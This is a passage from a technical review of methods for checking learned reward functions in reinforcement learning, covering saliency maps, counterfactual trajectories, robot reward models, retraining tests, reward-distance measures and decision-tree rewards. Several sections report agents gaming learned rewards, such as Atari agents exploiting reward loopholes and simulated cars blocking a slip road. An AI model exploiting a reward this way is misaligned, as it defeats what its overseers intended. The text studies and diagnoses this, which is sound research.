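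Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own. They used a version of Atari games that let them set the game's state directly, so every altered screen was one the game could produce. Blurring and grey squares, by contrast, create images the network has never seen and may handle unpredictably.

Atrey and colleagues first tested a popular explanation of how agents play Breakout, that they learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. The saliency maps seemed to support it, because the tunnel was highly salient. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways or reflected them, the saliency depended on the tunnel's position on the screen rather than following the tunnel.

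The second test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. The score's saliency stayed close to its original pattern in each case, but the agent's performance fell by different amounts. The correlations between changes in saliency and changes in performance ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

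In the third, an enemy's saliency had no consistent relationship with its distance from the player over 1,000 frames, and moving enemies closer barely changed it. To someone watching the game, nearby enemies had looked more salient than distant ones.

The Amidar result is the reverse of what Michaud and colleagues found in Seaquest, where removing the salient feature disrupted the reward's output but did limited damage to the policy. In Amidar, the agent's behaviour changed while the saliency map stayed nearly the same. So a saliency map can't be used to reliably predict whether behaviour will change.

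A claim about a reward is easier to test than one about a policy, because the reward network's output for a step doesn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. Atrey and colleagues recommend using a saliency map to form a falsifiable hypothesis and then changing the environment to test it, and the grid study does something close to this.

More recent work tries to make saliency maps less subjective. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of all the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and average it over a fixed set of inputs, which avoids picking out a few striking frames. They track these totals during training, compare them between agents trained under different conditions, check them with other saliency methods and relate them to measured behaviour. They study policies,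 but the same totals would work for a reward network. They agree that saliency alone can't establish that the agent uses a feature.

### Changing a whole trajectory

An altered image can show an impossible situation, and it reveals little about how a reward function scores a plan that takes several steps. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore compare two short trajectories that start in the same state and continue with different actions. Both are possible because the environment generates them. The reader sees both trajectories and the average reward of each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the reader can guess that the reward function penalises swerving or getting close to the other lane.

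There are far too many pairs to show, so the method scores each pair with a weighted sum of six criteria. The two trajectories should have very different average rewards (validity) but be similar (proximity) and short (sparsity). They should start where the policy strongly prefers some actions over others (state importance). Each new pair should differ from those the reader has already seen (diversity), and the alternative trajectory should be one that an agent trained on the reward could plausibly follow (realisticness).

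Wehner and colleagues propose two ways to search for good pairs. The simpler one follows the original trajectory to some state, forces three departures from it, and then lets the policy continue. The other, based on Monte Carlo tree search, builds the alternative one action at a time. It tries random continuations after each candidate action and keeps the action whose continuations score best. Both methods repeat the search from every state of the original trajectory and return the best pair.

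Wehner and colleagues tested the method in a grid that represents a burning building, where an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher. They learned the reward function from 1,000 expert trajectories, using adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. A second neural network stood in for the human reader. It was trained to predict average rewards from 800 pairs of trajectories, described by 46 hand-made features such as the number of people saved and the distance to the extinguisher. They then measured how well its predictions for new trajectories correlated with the actual averages.

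Tree search produced the most informative pairs, the simpler method came second, and random pairs were much worse. Tree search was also the slowest, at about 15 seconds per pair compared with 5 for the simpler method. Even so, no correlation was above 0.60, so the stand-in's predictions accounted for at most 36% of the variation in reward. Wehner and colleagues suggest that there were too few examples, or that the features left out something important. The learned reward also often gave different values to apparently similar situations, so there may have been no simple rule to learn.

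A large difference between the two rewards was the criterion most closely associated with informative pairs, while short trajectories hardly helped. Wehner and colleagues point out that this result probably wouldn't carry over to people, because people can't compare dozens of features at once as a network can. They ran no user study and tested only one reward in one environment. The search also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real road.

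Comparing trajectories doesn't remove the central objection either. The two trajectories normally end in different states, so the difference between their rewards may come from potential shaping and have no effect on behaviour. Comparing the discounted returns of pairs that also share an end state and a length would avoid this but leave fewer pairs.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods for explaining a reinforcement learning agent's actions have so far been limited to simplified environments such as grids and Atari games. To explain rewards, researchers have recently begun to alter the inputs of much larger models, including models that score text. *RewardExplainer* (2026), for example, rewrites a response to remove one chosen trait.

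### Reward models for robots

Many robotics researchers now use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, as the reward function. The model receives a video of the robot and an instruction, and outputs a score for how well the robot did. *RoboReward* (2026) reports simple mistakes by one such model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model scored a failed attempt to pull out a drawer 5 out of 5, and a successful attempt 2 out of 5.

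The instruction is part of the input, so a tester can change it too. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the video fixed and reworded the instruction, for example from "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" to "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The meaning is the same, so the score should be too, and a tester can recognise a contradiction without knowing the true reward. They used 2,390 trajectories from real robots and the 21,673 rewordings that remained after three language models filtered out any that seemed to change the meaning.

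Some trajectories got a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. When the rewording turned an action into a description of the result, or the reverse, this happened for 61% of trajectories with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 30% with GPT-5.1 and 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two smaller models trained specifically to score robot videos did better, at 9% and 11%. Larger general models were not reliably more consistent.

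These contradictions seem to matter in practice. When Jeung and colleagues used the models to choose the best of several recorded trajectories, models with fewer contradictions chose better ones, even when their average error was similar. Choosing among recordings is a much weaker test than training a policy.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) address the central objection more directly by predicting which errors in a reward will change a policy. They used Robometer, a reward model for robot videos, to train a robot's policy to open the middle one of several drawers. The policy succeeded more often after training, but it also opened the wrong drawer more often. Robometer appeared accurate by the usual measure, since a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen failure. The chance was only 54% when the failure was one in which the robot opened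 the wrong drawer.

Their prediction relies on a known result about training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. In the ideal case, such training multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(score / β), where β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace.

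Suppose a policy succeeds 17% of the time, opens the wrong drawer 14% of the time and fails in other ways 69% of the time. These rates are close to the robot's real starting figures, but the scores here are invented. If successes and wrong drawers both score 0.7, other failures score 0.2 and β is 0.5, training raises successes to 30% and wrong drawers to 25%. If wrong drawers scored 0.2 like the other failures, they would fall to 11%.

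Luo and colleagues tested this rule on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one cube and ignore a decoy. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements of the cubes would lead the policy to exploit Robometer's error. After training, the robot stacked the wrong cube 69% of the time in that arrangement, up from 20%, and this mistake didn't become more common in the other two.

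They also used an altered input to repair the reward. After each attempt, they rendered the video again with every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and gave Robometer the new frames. Robometer then no longer scored opening the wrong drawer as progress. The table gives the change in percentage points during training in simulation, followed by the rate of wrong-drawer failures in 120 trials on a real robot. The untrained policy's rate on the real robot was 8.3%.

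| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures | Wrong-drawer failures, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 24.2% |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 | 10.0% |
| Robometer, re-rendered video | +14.1 | +1.9 | 10.8% |

This is the best evidence so far that probing a reward can predict behaviour, though the prediction also requires a sample of what the policy already does. Unlike a saliency map, which treats all errors alike, the rule picks out those that training is likely to amplify. But it needed much more preparation than a map. Luo and colleagues had to anticipate wrong-object failures, and the repair needed a simulator that could redraw the scene. The rule also applies only to outcomes that the starting policy sometimes produces, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If the agent in Michaud and colleagues'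 imagined grid had never reached the object that removes the goals, its past trajectories would not show that the reward favoured going there.

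## The case for testing a reward by training a new policy on it

A policy in training can reach situations that the data used to check its reward never covered. For example, an agent that starts with random actions may visit places the original agent never did. If the learned reward is too high there, training will teach the agent to return to them. McKinney and colleagues therefore test a learned reward by training a new agent on it.

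They freeze the reward so that no further labels can change it, train a policy with random initial weights on it, and measure that policy's return under the true reward. They call the new agent the relearner and the original agent the sampler, because the original agent's runs supplied the clips for comparison. If the relearner does much worse than the sampler, the reward has failed. In their view, a method that produces such a reward hasn't really learned a reward function. At most, it has used the reward as a temporary aid to learn a policy from preferences.

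A sampler can do well on a faulty reward because the reward changes while the sampler trains. If the sampler finds a way to earn high reward for bad behaviour, people see that behaviour in the next clips, and their labels lower its reward. The reward only has to be accurate for what the sampler is doing at the time. The relearner trains only on the final version of the reward. It starts with clumsy behaviour that the sampler stopped showing long ago, and nobody corrects the reward when the relearner finds a new fault.

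### An early test on Atari games

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran a short version of this test on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). An oracle labelled 6,800 pairs of clips per game according to the game's true reward, and the agent also learned from recordings of an expert player. The researchers hid the score display, as Michaud and colleagues later recommended. For each game, they then froze the learned reward from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

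New agents trained on the finished reward didn't do significantly better than the originals in any game, even though a reward that no longer changes during training should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. There, the return under the learned reward kept rising while the true score fell sharply, because the agents had learned to exploit loopholes in the reward.

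The reward learned from the oracle's labels in Montezuma's Revenge had looked sound before this. When Ibarz and colleagues plotted it against the true reward, using the trained agent's own play, the two agreed well. Agreement on the first agent's behaviour therefore didn't predict what a second agent would do when trained on the learned reward.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that people should keep labelling while the agent trains, since they found that the agent persistently exploited the reward only when the reward was frozen. This works if people can supply labels throughout every training run, so it doesn't help someone who wants to learn a reward once and reuse it.

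### Better samplers, worse relearners

McKinney and colleagues looked for conditions that make these failures more likely. Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines forward speed with a penalty for effort. An oracle compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, spread evenly over 50 rounds, with random errors that followed the Bradley-Terry formula.

The experiment varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds. The sampler's total training ranged from one million to eight million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round, while the number of labels stayed the same. Ten rewards were learned for each setting and five relearners were trained on each reward, giving 50 relearners per setting. The relearners used the same algorithm as the sampler.

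With more training, the samplers earned higher true returns, but the relearners earned lower ones. Judging the rewards by the samplers would therefore have ranked the settings in the wrong order.

The proposed cause is a shortage of labels on poor behaviour. In an example dataset from the eight-million-step setting, most clips had a high true reward, while one from the one-million-step setting covered the whole range more evenly. As a rough illustration, suppose the sampler needs 500,000 steps (an invented figure) to learn to run well. With a million steps in total, it runs badly for half of the rounds, so about 1,000 comparisons involve poor running. With eight million steps, only about 125 do.

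The network then learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running, but has little information about how a robot gets from falling over to running. A new policy trained on this reward starts by falling over, so it needs guidance where the reward is least reliable.

This explanation is plausible, but McKinney and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. They don't report a direct test, which would add labels on poor behaviour to the eight-million-step datasets and check whether the relearners improve. The effect also didn't appear in a simpler task, a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. More sampler training didn't significantly harm the relearners there, and they did slightly better than their samplers. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a small grid either finds the best policy in every round or doesn't explore at all, which would make a gradual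 decline unlikely.

### False rewards in places the sampler never visited

The other proposed cause is a lack of labels for states the sampler rarely visits. In a 20 by 20 grid, for example, a wall with a gap two squares wide separates an inside half from an outside half, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. Once the sampler has learned this, it rarely goes outside, so few labels cover the outside squares.

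The reward network still outputs a number for each of those squares, and some are very high by accident. McKinney and colleagues call these high values reward delusions. If a delusion is higher than anything the agent can earn inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to go outside and stay there. Because the sampler has already settled inside, it can miss the delusion.

To test the rewards, they calculated a near-optimal policy for each one without trial and error. Over 20 runs with a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. They then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five, each trained on its own random resample of the labels, and used the average of their rescaled outputs as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers hardly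 changed.

Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. Suppose the outputs for 200 unvisited squares are random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the best visited square has a reward of 2. A single network has a 99% chance of giving at least one unvisited square a reward above 2. Averaging five independent networks reduces the standard deviation to 0.45 and the chance to less than 0.1%.

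The grid suits this remedy unusually well. The networks received each square as a separate input, so they learned little about one square from the labels on another, and their outputs for unvisited squares were probably close to random. Networks that learn from images or sensor readings may instead all make the same mistake. In the dashboard-light example, five networks may all learn to reward the light, in which case their average will too.

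McKinney and colleagues used oracles and simple true rewards, and they don't know whether the same causes explain the failures in Atari. They caution that both remedies, ensembles and shorter sampler training, may not help in larger tasks.

### Retraining on repaired rewards

More recent evidence is more encouraging. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written and use preferences to learn a correction:

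repaired reward = written reward + correction

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) corrects the written reward with a neural network. Each round, it trains a policy on the current reward, and an oracle compares this policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. If the written reward already ranks a pair correctly, training discourages changes to either trajectory's reward. If it ranks them wrongly, training favours lowering the worse trajectory's reward over raising the better one's. This suits written rewards that are too high for some unwanted behaviour.

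They applied the retraining test to three simulated tasks in which the written reward had a known fault.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Policy it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | Counts only average speed | Self-driving cars block the slip road so that others can't join |
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Restrictions stay strict even when infections are low |
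| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | The patient's health suffers |

After the repair, new policies trained with different random seeds reached nearly the best possible return in all three tasks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained for longer than they had during the repair, performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

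PBRR may pass more often because each round tests for the kind of fault that retraining exposes, by training a policy on the current reward and collecting labels on what that policy does. The written reward also gives the network a sensible starting point in places that no label covers. But the retraining results cover only PBRR, so they don't show which of these features matters, or whether a reward learned from scratch would have failed on the same tasks.

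For the insulin result, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues advise training new policies for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible when using that reward, but it implies that the reward is reliable only up to a certain amount of training. A stronger algorithm may reach the region where the reward is faulty in fewer steps.

### Why a low error is not enough

Checking the learned reward's predictions on new labelled data is much less work than training a policy on it, but it can't guarantee a good policy, as Skalse and colleagues explain in *STARC*. A low test error shows only that the reward is accurate on data like the test data, and training a policy changes what the agent does and therefore which steps occur.

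For example, suppose a learned reward is 10 too high on one unusual step and exactly right on all others. If that step makes up one in 1,000 of the test data, the average error is only 0.01. A policy that constantly repeats the step gets an average error of 10, a thousand times the test average. Training optimizes for high reward, so it is likely to find such a policy if one exists.

A useful measure of the distance between two rewards has to ignore harmless changes and still detect harmful ones. Subtracting one reward from the other can fail at both, even if the data covers everything. It counts harmless rescaling and shaping as differences, and it can miss serious differences when the rewards are small. For example, if the true reward is tiny, multiplying it by −1 changes the numbers very little but reverses the ranking.

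### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed such a measure, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward R to a standard form that is the same for all its shaped versions:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the average E are states and actions drawn independently at random. The formula adds γ times the average reward for a step that starts in s′, subtracts the average for a step that starts in s, and subtracts a constant. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 1, the reward for the step into s′ rises by γ, but the average reward for leaving s′ falls by 1. The formula multiplies that average by γ, so the two changes cancel.

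EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling a reward doesn't change the distance.

In one example, there are two rooms, A and B, and going from A to B earns a reward of 1. The discount is 0.9, and all combinations of rooms are equally likely. The shaped version of the reward uses a potential of 0 for A and 2 for B.

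| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.275 |
| Go from A to B | 1 | 2.8 | 0.275 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −2 | 0.225 |
| Stay in B | 0 | −0.2 | −0.225 |

Another reward might give 1 for going from B to A and nothing for anything else. Its raw values have a correlation of −0.33 with the original reward's, so the two look opposed. After conversion, the correlation is 0.98 and the EPIC distance is 0.10. This small distance is correct, because the best policy under either reward is to keep walking back and forth. A reward of 1 for staying in the same room has an EPIC distance of almost 1 from the original.

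*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity (2025)* points out that the exact standard form requires the reward for every possible step, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, EPIC has to estimate the averages from samples.

### From distance to lost return

Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small EPIC distance limits the regret, which is the true return lost by following the best policy for the learned reward instead of the best policy for the true one:

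regret ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true rewards. K accounts for the problem with test error, and must be large enough that neither of the two best policies ever takes any step more than K times as often as it occurs in the comparison data. In the earlier example, where a policy repeats a step that makes up one in 1,000 of the data, K is at least 1,000. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend using data, such as runs with random actions, that covers all realistic steps.

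The guarantee is weak in practice. If every true reward is either 1 or −1, regret cannot exceed 2 / (1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative unless the distance is below 1 / (8K). In a 10 by 10 grid with five actions and data spread evenly over the 500 possible steps, K can be as high as 500, and the distance would have to be below 0.00025. The stronger practical argument for EPIC is experimental, since Gleave and colleagues found that it predicted how well policies trained.

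A larger EPIC distance between the learned reward and the true one doesn't always lead to a worse policy. In McKinney and colleagues' 10 by 10 grid, this distance began to grow after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but new policies trained on the learned reward did no worse. EPIC's guarantee allows this, because it limits how much return can be lost when the distance is small but doesn't imply that a large distance lowers the return. In an environment where the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy gets the same return, so training on even a completely wrong reward doesn't lower it.

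### What DARD and STARC change

EPIC draws its states independently, so it evaluates the reward on steps that can't happen, such as a jump across the grid. This is deliberate, since those steps may be possible in another environment. But a learned reward's arbitrary output for such steps can distort the distance.

DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which Wulfe and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities. This can give a more relevant measurement if those probabilities are known, but Skalse and colleagues note that Wulfe and colleagues gave no bound on regret.

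Their own family of measures, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also uses the environment's probabilities. One version converts the reward as follows:

c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

V(s) is the average return from state s under some fixed policy, and the average runs over the next states S′ that the action can lead to. This removes both shaping and the redistribution of reward among an action's outcomes. The method then divides each standard form by its size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is therefore zero for the two equivalent wet-floor rewards described earlier.

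Skalse and colleagues proved that the STARC distance between two rewards bounds worst-case regret from above and below. If the distance is small, no policy that looks better under one reward can be much worse under the other, but if it is large, some such policy must exist. They also argue that the original EPIC bound is too narrow because it covers only the best policies. In their experiments, STARC tracked worst-case regret more closely than EPIC or DARD.

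A STARC distance applies to only one environment, so it has to be recalculated if someone dries the floor. EPIC is less precise about the training environment but makes fewer assumptions about the next one. Training may also produce less regret than the worst case, since the algorithm may never find the worst policy.

### The missing reference reward

All three measures need a second reward for comparison, and the true reward isn't available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest two ways around it.

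One option is to learn a stand-in for the true reward from a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of the true reward and a new reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, the new reward is within 0.15 of the true one. But someone still has to show that the stand-in is accurate.

The other is to learn rewards by several methods and see which ones are close together, since independent methods that agree are more likely to be right. They add that reading one reward in such a group could then provide some assurance about the rest. In principle, someone could read a tree and use a nearby network, though the bound on regret suggests that the two would have to be very close. Agreement is also weak evidence if all the methods use the same biased labels, as Kalra and Brown's tree and network for CartPole did.

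Another substitute compares how two rewards rank whole trajectories. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to do this in the same three tasks as the work on PBRR. They chose not to judge rewards by training policies because of the computation involved. The coefficient is 1 if the rewards order every pair of trajectories the same way and −1 if they disagree on every pair. In the insulin task, their method produced a reward with a coefficient of 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same realistic description of the goal scored 0.27. If no trajectories tie, these figures correspond to agreement on about 93% and 64% of pairs.

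They argue that the coefficient tests a reward on many kinds of trajectory, not only those it ranks highest. But the highest-ranked trajectories are the ones training will produce. Their 500 test trajectories came from policies in training on the true reward, so training did not push those policies to exploit faults in the learned one. A learned reward could rank all 500 correctly and still give far too much reward to behavior that appears in none of them.

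### What retraining can and can't establish

Retraining has two main advantages over test error and distance measures. People can watch the new agent and judge what it does, so retraining doesn't need a second reward function. The new agent also searches for high rewards itself, so the data doesn't have to cover every possible fault.

Testing a reward this way requires a lot of training. In the Atari test, each new agent needed 50 million steps, and results vary so much between runs that one relearner per reward is rarely enough.

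Gleave and colleagues object that a poor result can also come from the training algorithm. The Atari curves help distinguish some of these cases by comparing the learned and true returns. If the learned return rises while the true return falls, the agent is optimising successfully and the reward is wrong. If the learned return also stays low, the algorithm may have failed, or the reward may be too hard to learn from. On a benchmark, training another agent on the true reward with the same algorithm helps separate these two explanations. The problem doesn't arise in the two-room grid, because McKinney and colleagues calculated the policies directly.

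A good result can also be misleading. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. As long as A is available, every new agent goes there and the reward passes the test. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Michaud and colleagues' faulty reward would have passed in the same way in the grid with two goals. Retraining in several altered environments would catch more of these faults, but only if the tester thinks of the right alterations, and each one requires another round of training.

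Retraining can show that a reward fails without showing why. In the two-room grid, the new policies' poor performance showed that something was wrong, but McKinney and colleagues found the errors in the learned reward by drawing its value for every square. HalfCheetah has too many states for this, and the explanation for its failures is still a hypothesis.

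## How much performance a readable reward costs

A readable learned reward should make it easier to explain why a new agent trained on it fails, but people are unlikely to use one that trains much worse agents than a neural network does. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Decision Trees for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Custode (2023) notes that interpretable models see little practical use because people think they perform worse than black boxes, especially in reinforcement learning. That thesis is about tree policies, but Wehner and colleagues have the same concern about rewards. They argue that putting a reward in a readable form, such as a tree, can hurt performance, so they keep the network and explain it after training.

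Bewley and colleagues call reward trees competitive with networks, but think that some loss of performance may be acceptable in practical applications in exchange for a reward that people can read. The dispute is therefore about how large the loss is. Kalra and Brown's differentiable trees nearly matched a network on grids of digits but mostly did worse on Atari games. For trees that test one feature at a time, the main evidence comes from seven simulated tasks.

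### Four small tasks with labels from a program

Bewley and Lecue used four tasks: swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there, landing a spacecraft gently on a pad, crossing a maze to reach food while avoiding lava, and driving a car around four obstacles to a goal. Each task has a hand-written reward function, which they treated as the true reward.

Bewley and Lecue first trained an agent on the true reward and kept all the trajectories from its training, between 200 and 1,000 depending on the task. An oracle, a program with access to the true reward, labelled 600 pairs of these trajectories. They built one tree per task from the labels and trained five new agents on each tree from scratch. The new agents ended up as good as the first agent in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the lander and maze tasks. The maze tree's highest-reward leaf extended a little below the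 food, and some agents stopped there.

These runs are also retraining tests, since each new agent learned from a finished tree. The trees passed, whereas several reward networks in other studies had failed. But this test was easier in one respect, because the first agent's trajectories ranged from its clumsiest behaviour to its best. McKinney and colleagues suspect that some of the networks failed because they lacked labels on clumsy behaviour.

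Bewley and Lecue didn't train a network on the same labels, so their results show that a tree can be good enough for these tasks, but not how much better a network would have been. Because there is only one tree per task, the results also don't show how much they depend on which pairs the oracle labelled.

### The same tasks with labels from people

The survey reused the earlier trajectories. For each task, 62 people judged ten pairs each, which gave 620 labels. In the pendulum and lander tasks, agents trained on the resulting trees did only slightly worse than agents trained on trees from the oracle's labels. Training failed on the other two tasks. The maze agents got most of the way to the food but had no incentive to reach it, and the car sometimes reached its goal and sometimes made no move towards it. The participants' ranking of the tasks by how hard they were to judge predicted which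 ones would work.

Bewley and Lecue attribute the failures to causal confusion in the recorded trajectories. That can't be the whole explanation, because the oracle's labels on the same trajectories produced good trees for both tasks. A tree can therefore express a workable reward for the maze and the car. The difference probably lies in the labels or in the choice of pairs, which was essentially random in the survey. For example, the oracle always prefers 120 steps at the food to 60, while a person may think both agents simply reached it.

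So the two failures are weak evidence against trees in particular. A network might have failed on the survey labels too, but Bewley and Lecue didn't try one.

### Why an early freeze let performance decay

In the next experiments, the agent trained on the tree while the labels were still arriving. Bewley and Lecue froze the tree after 100 trajectories (200 for the car), and the agent continued training. With an oracle, the final results were slightly better than those from recorded trajectories for the pendulum and the maze, and slightly worse for the lander and the car.

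One author then supplied the labels for the maze and the lander. The agents soon earned high returns under the learned reward, but after the freeze at 100 trajectories their true returns gradually fell. In the maze, the region of highest reward included the food and some of the space around it, so an agent could collect the maximum without reaching the food. The lander's tree gave high reward for being close to the ground at any speed, and the agent learned to descend fast and crash.

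New labels would probably have corrected these faults, as they do for a sampler. An agent that stopped beside the food would have lost comparisons with one that reached it, and the next tree would have had a smaller region. Without new labels, the maze agent trained for 300 more episodes in which it could learn to stop short of the food.

Bewley and Lecue repeated both runs with the same number of labels but froze the tree later, after 300 of the 400 episodes in the maze and 190 of the 200 in the lander task. This time the true returns almost matched those of the agent trained on the true reward and didn't fall.

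The size of this change can be calculated from their rule for scheduling labels. In the first maze run, all 600 labels came within the first 100 episodes, while only about 66 did in the second run. Each of the other 534 compared a pair with at least one trajectory from after episode 100, when the agent was skilled enough for the exact edge of the food region to matter. For the lander, about 165 labels came before that point and 435 after it.

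The maze result is more convincing than the lander result because the maze tree stayed frozen for 100 episodes. The lander tree was frozen for only ten, which left hardly any time for a decline to appear. Each result comes from a single run with one person, who knew how the method worked. The oracle's trees for the same two tasks were frozen just as early without a comparable loss, so freezing early may be harmful mainly when the labels leave the reward vague.

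### Trees against networks in the aircraft tasks

Bewley and colleagues compare the two kinds of reward directly in aircraft experiments. In the Follow task, another jet flies straight and level in the opposite direction, and the agent must turn and join it. In Chase, the other jet moves erratically. In Land, the agent approaches a runway under a true reward with 15 terms, including g-force, engine thrust and a penalty for touching the ground too early.

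An oracle gave 1,000 error-free labels on 200 trajectories. Bewley and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times. The networks had three layers of 256 units and received the same 30 features as the trees. Most trees ended up with about 20 leaves.

The main measure is the oracle regret ratio:

(return with true reward − return with learned reward) / (return with true reward − return of a random policy)

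All three returns are measured with the true reward. In an invented example, an agent that uses the true reward has an average return of −500, a random policy has −5,000, and an agent that uses the learned reward has −725. The learned-reward agent falls 225 short of the true-reward agent, and the random policy falls 4,500 short, so the ratio is 225 / 4,500 = 0.05. A ratio of 0 means an agent does as well with the learned reward as with the true one, and 1 means it does no better than the random policy.

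The table gives the median ratio over the ten repeats, with the best repeat in brackets. The old split rule reduces the variation within leaves, and the new one reduces the number of wrongly predicted preferences.

| Task | Network | Tree, new split rule | Tree, old split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
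| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The tables in the 2022 and 2023 versions of the study have the same figures. The 2022 text gives 0.158 for the best new-rule tree on Follow, but the table gives that figure for the old rule. The 2023 text omits 0.158, so the correct figure for the new-rule tree is probably 0.057.

With the new rule, a typical tree lost 12%, 4% and 5% of the true reward's gain over random flying on the three tasks. The median network lost almost nothing, and on Chase, the second task, it did slightly better than the true reward. The tree therefore lost about 12, 7 and 4 percentage points more than the network.

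Changing the split rule alone removed more than half of the gap in Follow and Chase, and about a quarter of it in Land. Part of the gap that had seemed due to readability therefore came from a poor method of growing trees. The new rule is still greedy, which may explain some of the remaining gap. Bewley and colleagues also used the same penalty on tree size for every task and think that tuning it separately might help.

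The negative ratios look odd because no learned reward should beat the true one. Bewley and colleagues suggest that some learned rewards are better shaped, which makes them easier to follow. This is plausible because their agent plans only ten steps ahead when choosing each action, so a reward for getting closer to a goal can help when the goal is more than ten steps away.

### How much the ratio hides

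The ratio can be small even when there is a noticeable fault, because it divides the loss by the gap between random flying and flying with the true reward, and random flying is very bad in all three tasks. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.05, but the agent's total penalty is 45% larger than with the true reward. The best Chase tree had a negative ratio even though it never learned the ideal distance of 20 from the other jet. The shortest distance in any of its tests was 43.3.

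The ratio can also exaggerate differences in flight behaviour. Bewley and colleagues plotted 500 flights for the best reward of each type. On Follow, the flights from the best new-rule tree were almost indistinguishable from the network's, although the ratios were 0.057 and −0.010. On Chase, only eight of the 500 flights with the new-rule tree went below the safe altitude. Bewley and colleagues recommend looking at the flights as well as the numbers.

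Comparing the trees and networks by their accuracy on the labels would have led to yet another conclusion. On Follow and Land, the new-rule trees predicted the direction of more preferences correctly than the networks did, but the agents that used the trees did worse. This is probably because a tree can rank whole flights correctly by how long they spend in good and bad leaves, but gives an agent inside a large leaf no guidance about which way to go.

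The choice of agent also affects the comparison. The planner uses a fixed model of flight that Bewley and colleagues trained in advance, so earlier versions of the reward don't affect its behaviour, and running it with a finished reward is close to a retraining test. But the planner tries only 200 sequences of actions before each move, and a policy trained for much longer might find faults in the reward that the planner misses.

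The 2022 version includes one check of this, on the Follow task, with an agent that learns a policy by trial and error. That agent needed about 50,000 episodes to do as well as the planner did with 200. Trees grown by the old rule seemed to do best in the short runs and worst in the long ones, so the ranking of reward models can change with the amount of training. Bewley and colleagues did not have time to test whether this also happens in the other two tasks.

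### Whether the gap shrinks for complex rewards

The gap between networks and new-rule trees is largest on Follow, smaller on Chase and smallest on Land, and the true reward becomes more complicated in the same order. Follow's true reward is a weighted sum of three features. Chase's has four terms, with a sudden penalty below the safe altitude, and Land's has 15 terms, four of them sudden penalties. Bewley and colleagues tentatively suggest that the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, but say that testing this would take further experiments.

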